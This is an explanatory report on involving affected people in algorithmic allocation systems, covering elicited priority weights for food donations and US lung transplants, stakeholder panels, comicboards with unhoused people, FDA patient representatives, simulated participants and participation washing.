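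The participants also set the group weights. All but one thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the vote, because staff ran the service and knew all of it. Recipient organisations got 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. This gave each staff member about 15 votes out of 100 and each person from a recipient organisation three. The split mattered because staff put most weight on travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups weighted most of the factors more evenly.

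For every donation, each person's model ranks the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher then sees the top 12, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the system by replaying 1,760 donations from March to August 2018:

| | Dispatchers' choices | Participants' combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
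| Share of donations to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random reduced the Gini index even further, to 32, so the fall in inequality does not in itself show that the participants' judgements were useful. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, since neither random choice nor the dispatchers favoured those areas. But the evaluation replayed old records, so it cannot show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips or dispatchers would have followed the recommendations.

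Through the exercise, the charity's staff also discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. The volunteers' models varied widely, although staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. An organisation could learn about such differences from the individual models even if it never combined them.

### The weights for donated lungs in the United States

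Weights based partly on elicitation have decided who is offered a donated lung in the United States since 9 March 2023. The earlier system, which dated from 2005, compared how long patients would live with and without a transplant. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2024) gives the formula:

raw score = expected days lived in the first year after a transplant − 2 × expected days lived in the next year without one

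The factor of 2 is a value judgement in favour of the most urgent cases. Suppose patient A would live 50 days without a transplant and 200 with one, and patient B would live 100 days without and 280 with. A scores 100 (200 − 2 × 50) and B scores 80 (280 − 2 × 100), so A comes first. If the two quantities counted equally, A would score 150 and B 180, so B would come first.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, wanted a single score that would also cover factors such as distance and blood type. To help weigh them, it used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare criteria instead of cases. For each pair, they say which criterion matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 ("equal") to 9 ("extreme"). If someone says that urgency is twice as important as survival and four times as important as distance, and that survival is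 twice as important as distance, the weights for urgency, survival and distance are in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method calculates the weights that fit them best.

Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people took part, of whom 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients. They spent about eight minutes each on average, a short time for questions about who should live. Because hospital professionals were the largest group, Alcorn also calculated weights that counted six groups equally. Hospital professionals gave urgency 56% of the weight when balancing it against survival after a transplant, and members of the general public gave it 36%. The old formula gave it 67%.

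The exercise was advisory. Alcorn reminded the OPTN's Lung Committee that it was not an opinion poll, and the committee also considered the law, the existing policy and computer modelling. According to a response from AOPO, the association of organisations that recover donated organs, the committee later asked the public whether survival on the waiting list should count as much as survival after a transplant, or twice as much. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) presented the resulting proposal to the OPTN's board in December 2021.

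The first column below shows the 2020 results with the six groups counted equally. The other two come from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, published by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network.

| Criterion | 2020 exercise | Adopted weights | Revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
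| Survival after a transplant | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being under 18 | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having donated an organ | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency (mainly distance) | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The adopted weights resemble the survey's, but the committee gave the two medical criteria more weight and previous donors less. For placement efficiency, it could also draw on modelling. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) reports that a weight of 10% produced the smallest differences in transplant rates between regions. It also reports that lower weights led to fewer deaths and that changing the weight had a larger effect above 10%.

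The revision went into that more dangerous range. In October 2025, HRSA reported that hospitals and organ recovery organisations were offering lungs to patients out of the official order more often, and that the rise coincided with the new system. The OPTN's board responded with an emergency decision to raise the weight on placement efficiency to 15% and cut the other weights proportionally. HRSA expects this to shorten journeys and improve compliance, but not to solve the problem completely. In May 2026, some of the changes were already in force while the proposal was still open for public comment under the normal process.

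Those comments were often hostile. Several people wrote that the Lung Committee had unanimously opposed the change. William Simmons, a transplant patient, cited a letter, backed by 17 patient organisations, objecting that the public had had no chance to comment before the vote and that early modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients. An anonymous transplant physician wrote that out-of-order offers had already fallen and that enforcing the existing rules would have been enough.

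The people who answered in 2020 ranked placement efficiency last of the six criteria, but five years later the board could still raise that criterion's weight by half. Eliciting weights lets participants influence the initial rule but gives them no power to prevent later changes.

### AllotNet's synthetic respondents

In November 2026, Nowak published a design for eliciting judgements about humanitarian aid on a much larger scale. Participants work through 27 dilemmas in one of six languages. Each dilemma has too little money for everyone, and participants can choose a recipient or, sometimes, split the budget or refuse all the options. AllotNet then fits a logit model to the choices. It fits eight sets of weights rather than one set for everyone, and mixes them according to facts about the participant, such as country and language.

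Nowak has tested AllotNet's ability to recover moral priorities only on synthetic people. Nowak used a program to generate about 104 million responses from an invented population with known moral priorities, which AllotNet had to recover without being shown them. It passed all 16 checks that Nowak had set in advance. This is a useful test of the mathematics because the right answer is known, as it is not with real people. But it cannot show that real people have stable priorities of this form, or that a rule based on them would be good for anyone who needs aid. Nowak also scored real households from four published surveys, and in three of them the scores agreed fairly well with a standard measure of food consumption. But that measure was one of the inputs to the scores, and the comparison did not involve anyone's moral judgement. Only 12 people had tried the questionnaire, and six had finished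 it. Nowak treated their answers as internal testing and did not train the model on them.

Outsiders cannot yet debate the criteria either. AllotNet scores every option on seven criteria, but Nowak is withholding their names until August 2030 so that they do not influence future participants. That is reasonable for an experiment, but an aid agency could hardly use the system on real households without telling them the criteria.

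AllotNet's planner also gives larger households lower priority, which no participant chose. It compares how much of a household's need each dollar would meet, and gives the same credit for meeting half the needs of two people as for meeting half the needs of eight, even though by its own formula the basic needs of eight adults cost about 3.2 times as much as those of two. Nowak discloses this penalty. An organisation should test the final ranking as well as the elicited weights, because a later step in the calculation can override what people said.

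### Unstable answers and missing facts

Fitting a model to someone's answers assumes the person has settled priorities. At the food charity, some participants felt they were applying their own rules inconsistently, especially in the first few questions. One volunteer sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing a rule that size should not matter.

The method of asking also affected the answers. One staff member favoured short journeys when she chose between pairs, thinking about daily operations, but favoured poor areas when she wrote a scoring rule. She eventually picked the model based on her choices because she found it more practical. A shelter director instead kept the rule he had written, even though it predicted only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the fitted model. He thought that policy should follow from principles rather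 than case-by-case reactions.

Freedman and colleagues accept that people's moral judgements are inconsistent. One response is to treat the first answers as a draft, as Lee and colleagues did when they showed people their models and let them answer again. Another is to let participants hear evidence and argue before they answer. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) note in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* that advocates of deliberation criticise preference polls for ignoring how people learn and change their minds. Both responses take far longer than the eight minutes the lung exercise required. The housing office could at least repeat some questions a month later and give less weight to any result that depends on answers people reversed.

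Short case descriptions can also leave out details that people consider relevant. In the kidney study, the researchers dropped dependents from the list of features describing the imaginary patients, so a participant who thought that parents should come first had no way to express it. At the food charity, a staff member pointed out that a computer would never know that people at one organisation love peaches and bake peach pies.

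Leaving facts out can also protect people. Freedman and colleagues kept race out of their profiles so that the model could not learn participants' racial bias, and Lee and colleagues hid organisations' addresses for similar reasons. Whether an omission is justified therefore depends on whether the fact ought to influence the decision. Before running its survey, the housing office could ask caseworkers and applicants which facts they would need to choose fairly, and publish which facts it left out and why.

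### Minorities and strategic answers

*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that pooling people's answers can turn a disagreement into a fixed rule. In the kidney study, the fitted scores imply that about 70% of people would choose a 30-year-old who rarely drank but has cancer over a heavy drinker of the same age without cancer. Yet whenever the two compete in a tie, the software always picks the one who rarely drank.

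A majority vote would do the same, and a rule has to decide somehow. The loss is more serious when the minority knows something that others do not. Nowak cites earlier work showing that if people's choices depend on circumstances the model does not include, a single pooled Bradley–Terry model behaves like a Borda count and may rank first an option that harms a minority. If only wheelchair users realised that a "ground-floor" flat had three steps at the entrance, the model would treat their answers as random noise.

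Keeping groups separate makes such disagreements visible. The food charity's dispatchers can see how each group ranked an organisation, and one dispatcher said she might use this to choose between two similar organisations. The housing office could go further and require a caseworker to review any case where one group's ranking differs sharply from the combined ranking.

People might also answer strategically. Lee and colleagues consider this almost impossible in their system because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. Their argument seems right for a charity handling hundreds of donations a month. It is less convincing for housing, where applicants know their own circumstances and could exaggerate the importance of whatever applies to them. But staff can also exaggerate the importance of criteria that make their work easier, so this is no reason to ask only staff.

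### Questions that participants cannot reject

A stakeholder who compares two households has already accepted that software should rank them, that the listed facts are the relevant ones, and that there are too few flats. Delgado and colleagues report that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people may only select or evaluate options that others have defined. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to processing everyone's data at all, which it could not have expressed by choosing between welfare applicants.

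Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that this problem goes beyond surveys. They analysed 22 documents about a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, police surveillance in Detroit and surveillance rules in Oakland. They say public agencies record participation in forms that are easy to count, such as attendance figures and coded feedback, and that these records leave out demands not to use a system. They cite Robertson and Salehi (2020) and Feffer and colleagues (2023) among researchers who have proposed better ways to involve people, but doubt these are enough while the institution decides what counts as input.

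Defenders of elicitation can reply that the alternative is often worse. Somebody will set the weights for allocating kidneys, lungs or food donations anyway, and outsiders have even less to question if a committee does so privately. This argument is persuasive where nearly everyone accepts that the organisation must ration something, as with donated lungs. It is much weaker for a system that the organisation could decline to build, such as a fraud model, because a careful survey about its weights can make the decision to build it look settled.

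Before showing anyone a pair of households, the housing office could reduce this risk by asking whether software should rank applicants at all and, if not, what the office should do instead. It would have to report the answers to the city council separately, because no weight in the model can represent them.

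## Choosing and supporting representatives of vulnerable people

The housing office can ask applicants whether software should rank them, but it cannot meet all 3,000 households. The households it can reach most easily are probably not the ones in greatest danger, so someone has to speak for the rest. Besides representatives, organisations rely on stand-ins, such as caseworkers or relatives, who may know decision subjects well but lack their authorisation.

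### Who can speak for decision subjects

| Who speaks | What they know | Whom they answer to | How they can misrepresent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with direct experience | How the decision affects a life, and what the records leave out | Only themselves, unless others chose them | Their experience may be unusual or out of date |
| Elected or mandated delegates | The range of views among the people who chose them | Those people, who can replace them | People who never vote or join have no part in the choice |
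| Advocacy groups | Patterns across many cases, the law, how institutions work | Members, boards and funders | A funder's priorities or an old campaign may displace what members want now |
| Family members and carers | The daily needs of somebody who cannot easily speak | Often nobody | Their interests may conflict with those of the person |
| Frontline staff | How the process works and where it fails | Their employer | They meet only people who use the service, and may favour whatever eases their own work |

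Mixing these groups helps because they overlook different things. Amsterdam's Participation Council included members with first-hand experience of the welfare system as well as members who knew how to challenge it.

Staff are the most convenient stand-ins for vulnerable people, and an organisation can easily forget that this is their role. Pandey and Saxena found that in official documents about Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool, the "community" means service providers, while families appear as data subjects. An office that consults hostel staff should identify them as staff in its records.

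Advocates can also have ties that the people they speak for would not expect. National Center for Health Research's *The Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition Testified* presents one coalition's complaint that many consumer representatives on US drug and device committees have strong ties to industry. Relatives can have more personal conflicts, as in the housing office's case, where the woman is hiding from a family member, her violent husband.

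### Diverse Voices: panels that criticise a draft

Diverse Voices is a method for putting a nearly finished document in front of people whom its author would not normally consult. The Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington developed it in 2015 for papers on technology policy, drawing on value sensitive design. The housing office could use it on a draft of its requirements. It has seven steps:

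1. Two facilitators pick a polished draft whose author is willing to change it.
2. They list the direct and indirect stakeholders and choose at least three groups, giving priority to those that the technology could harm most and that have few other ways to be heard.
3. They recruit a separate panel of at least three people for each group. At least one must have lived the experience, and the others may be relatives or work for organisations that serve the group.
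4. They send panellists the draft at least two weeks ahead.
5. Each panel meets for 90 minutes. The facilitators show video clips and cartoons of the technology, ask for first impressions, and then spend about an hour on what the draft gets wrong or leaves out.
6. They group the comments by theme and send the author a memo that ties each point to quotations and page numbers.
7. The author revises the draft, and the panellists see the new version before publication.

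A panel takes about 40 hours of each facilitator's time and six hours of each panellist's.

The lab first tried the method on a paper about augmented reality, which overlays digital information on what a person perceives. It convened panels of women, people with disabilities, and people with experience of prison. The draft defined the technology as adding to the senses, but the authors changed this definition after the disability panel pointed out that the technology could replace a sense for a blind person, for example by giving spoken directions. A rule that switched such devices off in public toilets to protect privacy would leave a blind person who relied on one unable to find the way.

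The facilitators had expected women to worry about strangers watching them through these devices. The women on the panel were more interested in being able to follow a map without staring at a phone, which they thought would make them feel safer. The authors added this benefit to the paper alongside the privacy concern.

A second trial had less effect. A law professor had written a paper on how governments could promote automated driving, and the lab convened panels of young people, people who do not drive, and people on extremely low incomes. The last group objected that its proposals to raise fuel taxes, require more insurance and enforce existing laws more strictly would punish people who could not afford a newer car. A mother of two small children said she would drive unregistered and uninsured under such rules. The professor accepted much of the criticism but kept the recommendations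 because he believes driving is too cheap. He left the paper unchanged, and the panellists heard nothing more about it.

The youth panel, which included a 16-year-old, an educator and a parent, worried that the cars would record where teenagers went and expose them to the police and their own parents. Many parents would see this tracking as a benefit, which is a good reason to include at least one young person on such a panel.

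Other organisations have since used the method. Partnership on AI ran three panels in Seattle in 2019 on a draft about documenting machine-learning systems. Panels on Washington State courts' technology principles led to two new principles, one on human contact and one on access in different languages.

Three people cannot cover everything that matters to a group, and the facilitators decide which groups to ask. After the augmented-reality paper came out, Pokémon Go had players walking through unfamiliar streets with their phones raised. Some young men of colour said they would not feel safe playing it, a concern none of the panels had anticipated. The paper's lead author suggested always convening a panel on race.

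### Comicboards with unhoused people and frontline workers

Diverse Voices relies on panellists being able to read a long document. The paper on automated driving was 46 pages and written at roughly university level. Comicboarding needs far less reading, since participants are given a short comic strip, called a comicboard, and fill its blank panel with an idea.

*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) adapted the technique to study software that a US county had used for over two years to decide who gets housing first. The software uses an applicant's records from the county's databases to estimate how likely three events are if the person stays homeless for another 12 months: more than four emergency room visits, a mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes),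 and a jail booking. It uses these estimates to produce a score from 1 to 10, which determines the person's place on the waiting lists.

The researchers recruited 21 people. Twelve had experienced homelessness, and five of them were homeless at the time of the study. Another five worked for non-profit service providers, and four were county outreach workers. Each was paid $60 for a private session that lasted 108 minutes on average.

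There were eight comicboards, one for each part of the system's design, such as its task, its training data and the outcomes it predicts. A session went through each board in the same way:

1. The opening panels show a character facing one design decision. The character has no stated gender, and participants can discuss the character's situation without revealing their own.
2. A blank panel asks what the participant would do.
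3. The researcher shares a few anonymous answers from earlier participants, including people from the other groups. An applicant can therefore disagree with a county worker without having to face one.
4. For most boards, a last panel reveals what the county actually did, and the participant compares it with their own idea.

The board about whether the system addresses the right problem came at the end, when participants understood how the system worked. The last panel of that board stayed blank.

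Several participants objected to the software's target. One service provider said that hospital and jail stays measure what homeless people cost powerful institutions more than the harm they suffer. Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar fault in the hospital software that predicted cost, but participants without training in statistics found this one in under two hours.

County workers explained how the records could mislead. Some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. Someone who went every week and then stopped may have moved into a tent and be sicker than before, but would appear from the records to need less help. Participants also said that free clinics and street medical teams do not keep track of people's records, and that people who are new to homelessness may have none. One man had walked out of a hospital in pain after staff searched him three times for drugs.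 The man at the railway station could have a low score for any of these reasons.

Some participants opposed ranking people for housing at all. They wanted the county to provide more homes or to help people as soon as they lost their housing.

The sessions also revealed a disagreement between a service provider and some of the unhoused people whom providers might have represented. The provider argued that a system that ignores race cannot be fair, because Black people face discrimination every day. Several unhoused participants, including one who is African American, wanted race left out. The sample is too small to show which view is more common among homeless people, but interviews with providers alone could have missed the objection to including race.

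Kuo and colleagues did not compare comicboards with ordinary interviews, so the comics may not be the only reason for the results. They also studied a finished system, and they warn that developers who have already invested heavily in one may accept only small changes. Some service providers contacted the county with their concerns afterwards. The researchers leave for future work the question of how an agency should build such criticism into its software.

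### Co-design with people in crises

Aid organisations often work with people who have lost their homes, speak several languages and depend on the organisation for food. CDAC Network's *Co-designing AI solutions with crisis-affected communities*, a how-to note from a British charity, warns that AI projects can become experimental and extractive if these people have no meaningful part in them. More detailed instructions appear in McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance*, which the same charity published in May. They cover four stages:

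1. **Before choosing AI.** The organisation discusses the problem with the community before it presents AI as an option. It identifies who would be affected, explains with stories and demonstrations how AI works and fails, and announces which decisions are open.
2. **Design.** A core group from the community attends several workshops. Together with the organisation, it agrees on the system's aim, its risks and its "red lines", things that the system must never do, such as processing information that identifies individuals.
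3. **Testing.** People try the finished system in the languages they actually speak. They look for mistranslations, missing negatives and false assumptions, for instance that every family has registration papers.
4. **Use.** The organisation starts with a small pilot, tells everyone affected before the launch, and keeps asking for feedback. If it later switches the system off, it explains why and what will happen to the data.

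A missing "not" could turn "you do not need to register again" into its opposite and send hundreds of people to queue unnecessarily. A supplier's tests are often in English and would not catch the error.

McElhinney and colleagues also advise organisations to identify early the people whom the system affects but who will never attend a workshop, and to decide how to represent their interests in the design. For example, if a model infers a village's needs from phone data, its estimates also cover people who have no phone.

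This is the only one of the three methods that begins before anyone has proposed a system, which makes refusal a realistic outcome. It is also the most demanding. In the first weeks after an earthquake, an aid agency may have no time for a series of workshops, and members of the core group may have to move on between workshops. The guidance gives instructions but no trial results to compare with those of the other two methods. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* (2026) describes the wider framework, which the charity had revised by August.

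### Recruitment, pay and access

People who avoid an institution are missing from its records and will also be missing from any panel it recruits through its own services. Kuo and colleagues found their unhoused participants through county workers and service providers whom the participants already trusted. This was sensible, since unhoused people have reason to be wary of researchers, but it probably missed those who avoid both county workers and service providers. One medical provider in the study said the county should worry about "who's not in the waiting room".

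The housing office could recruit through soup kitchens, libraries and former applicants, who can each bring someone they know. It could also require that at least a third of participants have files of one or two pages. Recruitment takes longer for some groups than for others. In the trial on augmented reality, the facilitators spent 20 hours finding the disability panel and 50 hours finding people with experience of prison. If an office allows the same time for every group, it will recruit the fewest people from the groups that are hardest to reach.

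McElhinney and colleagues regard unpaid co-design as another form of "participation washing", in which an organisation uses people's presence to make a decision look legitimate. Kuo and colleagues paid $60, or about $33 an hour. The panellists on automated driving received $150 for about six hours, or $25 an hour, and those on augmented reality received nothing.

Paying representatives can harm them if the payment counts as income. Suppose the man at the station receives a benefit that falls by one dollar for every dollar he earns above $100 a month. Two $75 sessions in one month would leave him only $100 better off, and he might be accused of fraud if he didn't report them. Before inviting anyone, the housing office should ask the benefits authority in writing how it will treat the payments. The office can then spread sessions over several months or, if the rules treat these differently,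 offer part of the payment as travel, meals or childcare. Some authorities count gift cards as income too.

The budget has to cover access from the start, including interpreters, sign language, documents that work with a screen reader, step-free rooms and enough breaks. Location matters too. Kuo and colleagues let unhoused participants choose between meeting on campus, by video or by telephone. The organisers of the panel on extremely low incomes held it at an organisation that some of its clients already visited.

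Training lets people question a system instead of only reacting to it. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) describes a panel of 14 patients at Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California. The patients receive basic training in AI and meet monthly to discuss plain descriptions of tools the hospital is assessing. Ethicists then combine the patients' views with those of clinicians and developers to advise the hospital's leaders. After a year, law professor Michelle Mello wrote that the patients had provided useful advice without delaying the assessments. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, but they ran the programme or served on it, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

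Patients who spend years on a hospital panel may come to think like staff. Fixed terms reduce this risk, though every departure means training somebody new. An organisation could stagger terms so that experienced members overlap with newcomers.

### Protection and consent

An applicant who criticises the housing office is criticising the people who decide whether they get a home. Even if no caseworker would retaliate, the applicant cannot know that, and may keep quiet or say what the staff want to hear.

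McElhinney and colleagues advise organisations to work with local partners before any meeting to identify who might threaten participants. They recommend letting people comment remotely under a pseudonym, keeping contributors' identities out of public documents, and arranging legal or emergency help in advance. Kuo and colleagues told participants that the researchers worked independently of the county, and published only combined figures on participants' backgrounds. But county workers helped with recruitment, so some may have known who had been invited.

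The housing office could hire a university or a tenants' organisation to recruit participants and hold the list of their names. It should also promise in writing that taking part will not affect anyone's rank, and make sure caseworkers cannot open the list. A complaints route outside the office would let people report a suspected breach of this promise.

Taking part can also give someone an unfair advantage. After learning how the county's score worked, one participant planned to send in new medical documents to improve her chances. She was entitled to do so, but other applicants did not have that information. The housing office should therefore give every applicant the same explanation it gives its representatives.

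A guardian's signature alone is not enough to involve a child or an adult with impaired capacity. For a child, the organisation should normally get both a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, and accept a refusal from either. But a teenager who has fled home, for example, cannot safely ask a parent, and local law may allow an independent advocate to help instead. Adults with dementia or a learning disability may be able to decide whether to join a one-hour conversation even if they cannot manage their finances. The organisation should explain the session in simple terms, ask them to say in their own words what will happen, and check during the session that they want to continue. If someone cannot consent even with support, a carer can describe their needs, but the record should show that the views are the carer's.

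### The FDA's patient representatives

The best-established model for this work comes from medicine. During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded a say in the design of drug trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale, began formally involving patients in 1988, and by 1993 a patient representative had served on one of its advisory committees. Lenhart (2026) reports that there are now more than 200 patient representatives (*The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*).

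Representatives must be patients or caregivers and need no scientific training, according to the FDA. They join for four years, and the agency calls on them when it needs their view of a particular disease or product. They receive background documents two to three weeks before a committee meeting and can ask staff questions. The agency pays for their time at the meeting and covers travel and hotels for those who live more than 50 miles away. It also screens them for conflicts of interest.

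Agency staff told researchers that representatives ask questions that nobody else would raise, and Lenhart reports that some clinicians changed their thinking as a result. But the programme has several weaknesses:

- **Uneven votes.** Representatives can vote on committees that review drugs, but not on panels that review medical devices. Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* adds that some committees have no patient representative at all.
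- **Irregular work.** Some representatives serve several times a year, and others are never called during their four years.
- **Narrow questions.** Because the agency recruits people for particular diseases and products, they have little opportunity to raise problems that affect all patients.
- **Unknown influence.** Patients have complained that they do not know whether their advice changed a decision. The agency has since tried to tell them more.
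- **Conflict rules.** The rules make it hard for a patient to work with both the agency and a drug company, although both need patients' advice. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has also criticised the agency for not publishing how it judges possible conflicts among guest speakers at committee meetings.

The programme also depends on committees meeting. Sutter (2025) reported in *US FDA Advisory Committee Meetings In Jeopardy After Layoffs* that job cuts had disrupted the usual process for organising the meetings, though the agency called some employees back.

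Patients can also speak at the FDA's public hearings without being representatives. The Harvard Gazette interview *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) raises the worry that people who had bad experiences with a drug may not attend. Similarly, a public meeting about housing software could draw mostly people who have already received a flat.

### Lenhart's proposal for AI systems

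Lenhart wants the US government to create a similar programme for people affected by AI decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Patients already advise on how much risk is worth taking for relief, and help to decide which outcomes a trial should measure and what counts as a harmful side effect. These people could similarly advise on acceptable error rates, and help to choose a system's performance measures and define what counts as a reportable incident.

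The first recommendation is that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, should hire decision subjects as temporary government employees to advise on risks, tests and performance when it buys AI systems. The second is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should involve decision subjects when it drafts standards for particular uses of AI, such as hiring. The third is that Congress should include a flexible programme in future AI laws, using wording based on the 2012 law that strengthened the FDA's programme.

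For hiring software, Lenhart suggests finding representatives through job centres and libraries. They would receive training in how the agency works and how to argue their position with industry experts. An evaluation would examine their experience and their effect on decisions.

Procurement is a good place to start, because a buyer can still reject a product or insist on changes. Companies might then also sell the improved version to private customers. But the analogy with medicine is weaker in two respects. Patients usually know which drug they are taking and can find others who take it, whereas Lenhart acknowledges that rejected job applicants may not know that software scored them. Patients can also usually refuse an approved drug, but an applicant for public housing cannot refuse the office's software and still get a flat. The second difference is a reason to give decision subjects more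 power than patients have. Lenhart proposes only to consult representatives, and does not settle how much weight their advice should carry.

### Simulated participants

A language model can play a homeless applicant at any hour, in many languages and for a few cents. Organisations that struggle to recruit real people may therefore be tempted to ask a model what those people would say.

The best-known evidence in favour comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer a standard social survey as each person. The model matched participants' original answers 85% as well as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. This is impressive, but the method required a long interview with each person,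 so it offers no way to represent someone nobody has managed to meet.

The evidence is less encouraging when a model has only a label, such as "a blind woman". In 2025, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson published a comparison of four language models with 3,200 people from a range of demographic groups. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders imagined members would say than to what members said about themselves. The models' answers also varied less than people's did. Current models are much more capable than those in either study and may imitate people better, but they still lack information about a local clinic that keeps no records unless somebody has written it down.

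The facilitators of the augmented-reality trial had read research on how women feel about being watched in public, but they still wrongly predicted the main reaction of the panel of women. A model trained on similar research could easily make the same mistake, and no one would be there to correct it.

Even a model that imitated applicants perfectly would have no mandate to represent them, because they did not choose it and cannot replace it. It would also be unaffected if the housing office ignored its advice. Staff could still use a model to prepare, for example to find confusing wording in a comicboard or list objections they have overlooked. The office should record those objections as its own preparation and leave them out of any count of the people it consulted.

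## Giving representatives authority over the design

Even representatives with training, pay and a clear mandate can have all their advice rejected if the institution alone decides what to do with it. Their authority depends on what happens when they and the institution disagree. In a consultation, the institution can go ahead anyway. In a shared decision, neither side can go ahead without the other's agreement. If the representatives have control, they can go ahead even when the institution objects.

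### From consultation to control

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in its programmes for poor neighbourhoods, drew finer distinctions in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs in three groups, listed here from most to least powerful, with an invented housing-office example for each.

| Group | Rung | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
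| Citizen power | Citizen control | An applicants' organisation runs the allocation and hires the staff |
| | Delegated power | Applicants hold most of the seats on the board that approves the ranking rule |
| | Partnership | The office and the applicants' organisation must both agree to the rule |
| Tokenism | Placation | Two hand-picked applicants advise a board of twelve |
| | Consultation | Applicants fill in a survey |
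| | Informing | Applicants get a leaflet |
| Non-participation | Therapy | Applicants attend a course on coping with the wait |
| | Manipulation | The office puts applicants on a committee so that it can print their names on its plan |

The same people can be on different rungs for different decisions. The definition of need might require applicants' agreement, for example, while they learn about the choice of vendor only from a leaflet. Arnstein also admitted that the ladder presents citizens and officials as two uniform groups, although each is divided. Among applicants, the mother in the hostel and the man at the railway station could want opposite rules.

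Formal rights are only part of what gives people power. In 1975, Norway's main trade union confederation and employers' federation signed an agreement on computer systems at work. Employers had to explain planned systems in plain language, early enough for workers to respond, and workers could elect their own data stewards. Formally, this gave workers little more than information and consultation, but their unions could bargain over the results and ultimately strike. Pandey and Saxena similarly argue that workers' influence in UTOPIA, a later Scandinavian project, depended on union power that their employers did not control.

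Housing applicants cannot strike, and withdrawing an application hurts only the applicant. Any leverage they have over the software must therefore come from a law, a contract or a public promise.

Such leverage is rare in AI projects. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers that called their own approach participatory and interviewed 12 of the authors. Most projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the main design decisions. Interviewees often wanted to share more power but lacked the time or money, and some projects used human or algorithmic stand-ins for participants. Since the review covered only projects that advertised participation, the typical AI project probably involves people even less.

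### Participation washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Sloane, Moss and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images for a model are doing work, and people who answer a survey about it are being consulted. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which participants have some power. Participation washing is the practice of presenting work or consultation as shared power.

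Teaching people about AI does not remove this risk. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) draws on fieldwork in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement. It attributes the risk more to the unequal power between aid agencies and the people who depend on them than to a lack of technical knowledge. Some communities there had been consulted before and then ignored, so they had little reason to expect anything different from a meeting about AI.

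Before inviting representatives to a meeting, an organisation can check whether they will have any authority by listing the decisions they could reverse. If the list is empty, it should call the meeting an information session.

### The legibility trap in Detroit and Oakland

Pandey and Saxena offer an explanation of why participation changes so little even when officials are sincere. They borrow from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify the world into standard categories so that they can administer it. Agencies that have to prove they involved people simplify participation in the same way. According to Pandey and Saxena, a "legibility trap" arises when three conditions hold:

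- The agency answers only for what it has recorded.
- It fixes the categories of the record before anyone speaks.
- The objections that would constrain it most do not fit those categories.

Suppose the housing office's feedback form has boxes for accuracy, privacy, ease of use and "other". If 40 applicants write that they do not want software to rank them, the summary might report 40 comments under "other". That count would be accurate, but the city council would not learn from it that anyone objected to being ranked by software.

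Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents, of which eight concerned Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool and seven each came from Detroit and Oakland. For each document, they noted who appears as a speaker, which words describe people's input, where in the text that input appears, and how officials justify the decision. They also compared each document with other sources to find out what input it left out.

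Detroit's police department signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or city council approval, and added the technology to Project Green Light, its surveillance camera programme. Civil rights groups opposed it at several council hearings, but in September 2020 the council voted to extend the contract. The organiser Tawana Petty had told council members that the technology was racially biased and that Detroit was using it on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Council member James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. In Pandey and Saxena's reading, an objection to the system's existence was treated as one preference to weigh against another.

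The campaign did win a local law in 2021 that requires Detroit to hold a public hearing and a council vote before it deploys new surveillance technology. But the law makes an exception for emergencies, which the police define and the council approves in closed session. Petty predicted that the police would use repeated extensions to get around the law.

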